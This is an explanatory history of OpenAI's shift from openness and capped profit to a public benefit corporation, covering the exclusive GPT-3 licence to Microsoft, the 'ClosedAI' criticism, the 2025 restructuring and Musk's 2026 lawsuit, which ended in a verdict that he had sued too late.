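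The API opened GPT-3 only in a limited sense. Tens of thousands of people applied for access, and customers could build on the model, but OpenAI kept the weights.

On September 22 Scott announced that Microsoft would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products. Microsoft (2020) presented the licence as a way to democratize AI. In its own post that day, OpenAI left out the word "exclusive" and stressed that developers would keep their access to the API. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave Microsoft "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". So others could still use GPT-3 as a service, but no one outside OpenAI except Microsoft could work with the code.

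OpenAI had announced in 2019 that it would license technology to Microsoft, but it had called Microsoft a preferred partner, not an exclusive one. The licence also made it harder to separate OpenAI's safety reasons for secrecy from its commercial ones. Keeping a model behind an API can limit misuse, because its owner can cut off a customer who abuses it. Safety might also justify giving the code to only a few trusted organizations, but it doesn't explain why one of them should pay to be the only one, which is an ordinary commercial arrangement. MIT Technology Review drew the harshest conclusion in the subheading of *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), which said OpenAI was "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world".

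On Twitter, the user @WholeMarsCatalog tagged Musk and wrote that OpenAI was supposed to democratize the technology, not give Microsoft an exclusive licence. A second user replied, "Might as well rename it ClosedAI." Musk responded on September 24, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Neither phrase was entirely new. Anima Anandkumar had called the GPT-2 policy the opposite of open in 2019, and in July of that year Packt wrote that experts saw it as a move towards "closed AI". Business Insider also found the dismay over the licence on Twitter, so the best-documented use of the "ClosedAI" joke is from Twitter, not r/MachineLearning. Musk later softened his charge when Microsoft's lawyer asked him about the tweet in court in 2026. He said that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had afterwards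 assured him OpenAI was still free to release its technology to the public.

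## How the objections fared, 2021 to 2026

In 2019, OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower cap than the first round's 100x, and for a while it did. When Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, he apparently meant only for new investments, so the first investors kept their old terms. A single-digit cap was still lower than the 10x or 20x cap TechCrunch had suggested in 2019.

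The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's profit cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge. At that rate a cap doubles in just under four years, and a 7x cap would exceed 40x after ten. In 2019 some critics had wondered what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap from 100x to 1,000x. If the rule covered first-round investors, their cap would have reached 1,000x by about 2038 without any further decision.

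### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that OpenAI would give up the cap and move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He said the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

This reason is weak by itself. If many companies share the market, OpenAI's investors are less likely to reach their caps, so the caps cost them little and OpenAI gains little by removing them. Altman came closer to a convincing reason when he wrote elsewhere in the letter that serving everyone who wanted AI would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. Investors who can choose among several AI companies will probably prefer one that doesn't limit their returns. Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of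 Chicago's business school, replied that a cap of 100x did not really hold back fundraising. He was probably right about 100x, but OpenAI had given later investors much lower caps.

Large returns were also no longer hypothetical. In January 2023 Microsoft's president projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion. By October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. That value was on paper, but investors now had a practical reason to care about a limit that journalists had once laughed at.

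### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. By late 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to about 23.3 percent, presumably because OpenAI had issued shares to others.

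The nonprofit now owns a fixed number of shares instead of a claim on whatever was left above the investors' caps. These shares are worth something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The nonprofit also has a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price, the more it gets.

Anyone who thought in 2019 that the cap would never take effect should see this exchange as a gain for the nonprofit, but anyone who took OpenAI's forecasts of AGI seriously should see it as a huge loss, because the nonprofit gave up its claim to nearly everything above the caps in return for about a quarter of the company and an unspecified bonus. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the second view in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit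 interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compared OpenAI's account of the deal to that of a robbery victim who haggles the mugger down to half his money and then says he has been "recapitalized". The value of the rights the nonprofit gave up, and so the size of its loss, depends on how likely OpenAI was to pass the caps.

Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, gave its side in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report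 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025 percent of those holdings. But the restructuring had closed only two months before the year ended, and most of the wealth was in shares of a private company.

### Who controls the company

Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control". On paper it has considerable power. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Its safety committee can order changes to a new model or stop its release, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described as a veto. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the deal. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only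 the mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's rights.

The Foundation's board can hardly act as an independent check on OpenAI Group's directors, because dismissing them means dismissing its own members. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that one of the shared directors would leave the company's board within a year. The overlap does less harm than it might, because the Foundation's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

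In 2019 critics asked what would prevent OpenAI from changing its terms again. Neither the cap nor the board did, and the board approved the 2025 terms unanimously. The board's strongest show of independence was dismissing Altman in 2023, but he soon returned. Public officials were the only outsiders who demonstrably limited the change. OpenAI had planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The critics were right that OpenAI might not keep its terms, but most of them had focused on the investors and the board rather than on state law.

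### GPT-4 and the return of "ClosedAI"

OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights in 2019 but disclosed the model's size. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

Critics on Twitter responded with the joke they had made in 2020. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quoted Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute, who didn't mind OpenAI sharing nothing but thought it should at least rename itself ClosedAI. Ben Schmidt, of the mapping company Nomic AI, said the report "proudly" disclosed nothing about the training data. Emad Mostaque changed the web address on his Twitter profile to one beginning "actuallyopenai". He had a commercial interest in the joke because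 he ran Stability AI, a competitor that gave its models away. None of these comments is on record as an r/MachineLearning post.

One prediction from 2019 came true with GPT-4. After the Microsoft deal, a forum commenter had understood Brockman to mean that OpenAI might keep more of its technology private for business reasons. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited competition as a reason for withholding details. OpenAI's chief scientist, Sutskever, said of the company's earlier openness in an interview with The Verge, which Mollman quoted, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," because giving away very powerful AI would be dangerous. But he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

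OpenAI's lawyers gave a similar account at the 2026 trial. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, they told the jury that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate in 2022 to remove the open-source goal because it didn't want to speed up its competitors. Researchers who had suspected that a company with investors would start guarding its work from rivals were right about the incentive, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI's safety reasons for withholding GPT-2 were insincere.

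### What Sutskever had meant by "open"

By 2023 Sutskever was describing openness as a mistake that OpenAI had since recognized, but his 2016 email to Musk suggests that he had never expected it to last. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange on March 5, 2024, days after Musk first sued (OpenAI, 2024).

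OpenAI used the email to argue that Musk had understood the mission all along. It is strong evidence against Musk, who had tweeted in February 2023 that he named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source. It is a weak response to other critics, because researchers outside OpenAI couldn't have known about it, and OpenAI did not warn them that it would publish less until it wrote the Charter two years later. The email gave people who felt misled a better case than they had in 2019, because it showed that OpenAI's leaders had privately settled on a narrower meaning of "open" while outsiders still assumed the wider one.

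Altman partly agreed with the critics in early 2025, when someone asked about releasing model weights during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, as recorded by Willison (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter wasn't its highest priority. Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, had already admitted to the opposite mistake of having been too open.

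In his May 2025 letter Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to open source "very capable models". That August it released gpt-oss, two language models whose weights anyone could download. This gave researchers the kind of access they had demanded in 2019, but not to OpenAI's best models.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk took the complaint about the mission to federal court on August 5, 2024, when he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He added Microsoft as a defendant that November. He accused the OpenAI defendants of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, or unfairly profiting from his gifts, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to award $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

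Donors usually can't sue just because a charity has changed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a gift creates a charitable trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose. Her example was a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, rather than for the hospital in general. Musk said he had given his money for the safe development of open-source AI, to benefit humanity and not to enrich anyone. OpenAI said the money was general support. The "Yup" in the 2016 emails weakened Musk's claim about open source, but it had little bearing on whether insiders could enrich themselves.

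Musk's lawyers produced a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*. In 2019, when Brockman was on the board, critics had worried about giving board members a financial interest in the company. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit was now worth $200 billion and could do far more good than the original charity.

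The parties gave different figures for Musk's donations. At the trial, his lawyers used $38 million, which Piedmont Exedra described as cash and other valuable services. Another figure from the lawsuit, $44 million, covers 2016 to 2020, and OpenAI put the total at less than $45 million. Musk had tweeted in 2023 that he gave about $100 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he had made quarterly donations and paid the rent on an OpenAI office. His direct donations stopped in 2017, so rent or other later support may explain the gap between $38 million and $44 million, but this can't be confirmed from either side's published figures.

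### Why 2019 and 2020 mattered in court

The jury had to decide first whether Musk had sued in time. The clock started once he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. The judge set these limits:

| Claim | Date of suit | Time limit | Too late if he knew before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI defendants) | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI defendants) | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
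| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

(Piedmont Exedra also gives 2022 for the Microsoft date in one place, but three years before the suit is 2021.)

The public record of 2019 and 2020 therefore helped the companies critics had attacked. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm, with the 100x cap, more than two years before the earliest cutoff. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited Musk's September 2020 tweet calling OpenAI "captured" by Microsoft, and argued that if Musk believed this in 2020, he knew enough to sue then. The defence was awkward because the companies also maintained that they had done nothing wrong, but they could argue that Musk had no case and had sued too late even if he had one.

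Musk had to explain why the changes that upset so many people in 2019 had not alarmed him. He said the Microsoft deals of 2019 and 2021 were acceptable and the breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. The documents don't quite support his claim about the caps, since Altman still called the capped-profit structure "current" in May 2025. Musk may have been thinking of the 20 percent annual increase in the caps, which the press reported in 2023.

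Musk's testimony about the cap made this harder. He had said that OpenAI did not violate its agreement to remain a nonprofit as long as investors' profits were capped. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, reminded him of this on April 30, 2026, Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is." If the cap was "super high", he said, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). Many critics had said the same about the 100x cap in March 2019. The objection was reasonable, but it undercut his timeline, because OpenAI had published the 100x figure that month.

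### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late on every claim. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form. It therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one. Savitt told reporters that the decision was "substantive" and that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". He was right that they had weighed evidence about what Musk knew and when. But they made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept its promises, so the verdict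 doesn't show that the critics of 2019 were wrong about the mission.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026) reported that on May 26 Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal, along with a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims. The judge pointed out that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk learned enough to sue is a question of fact, and a jury had already answered it.
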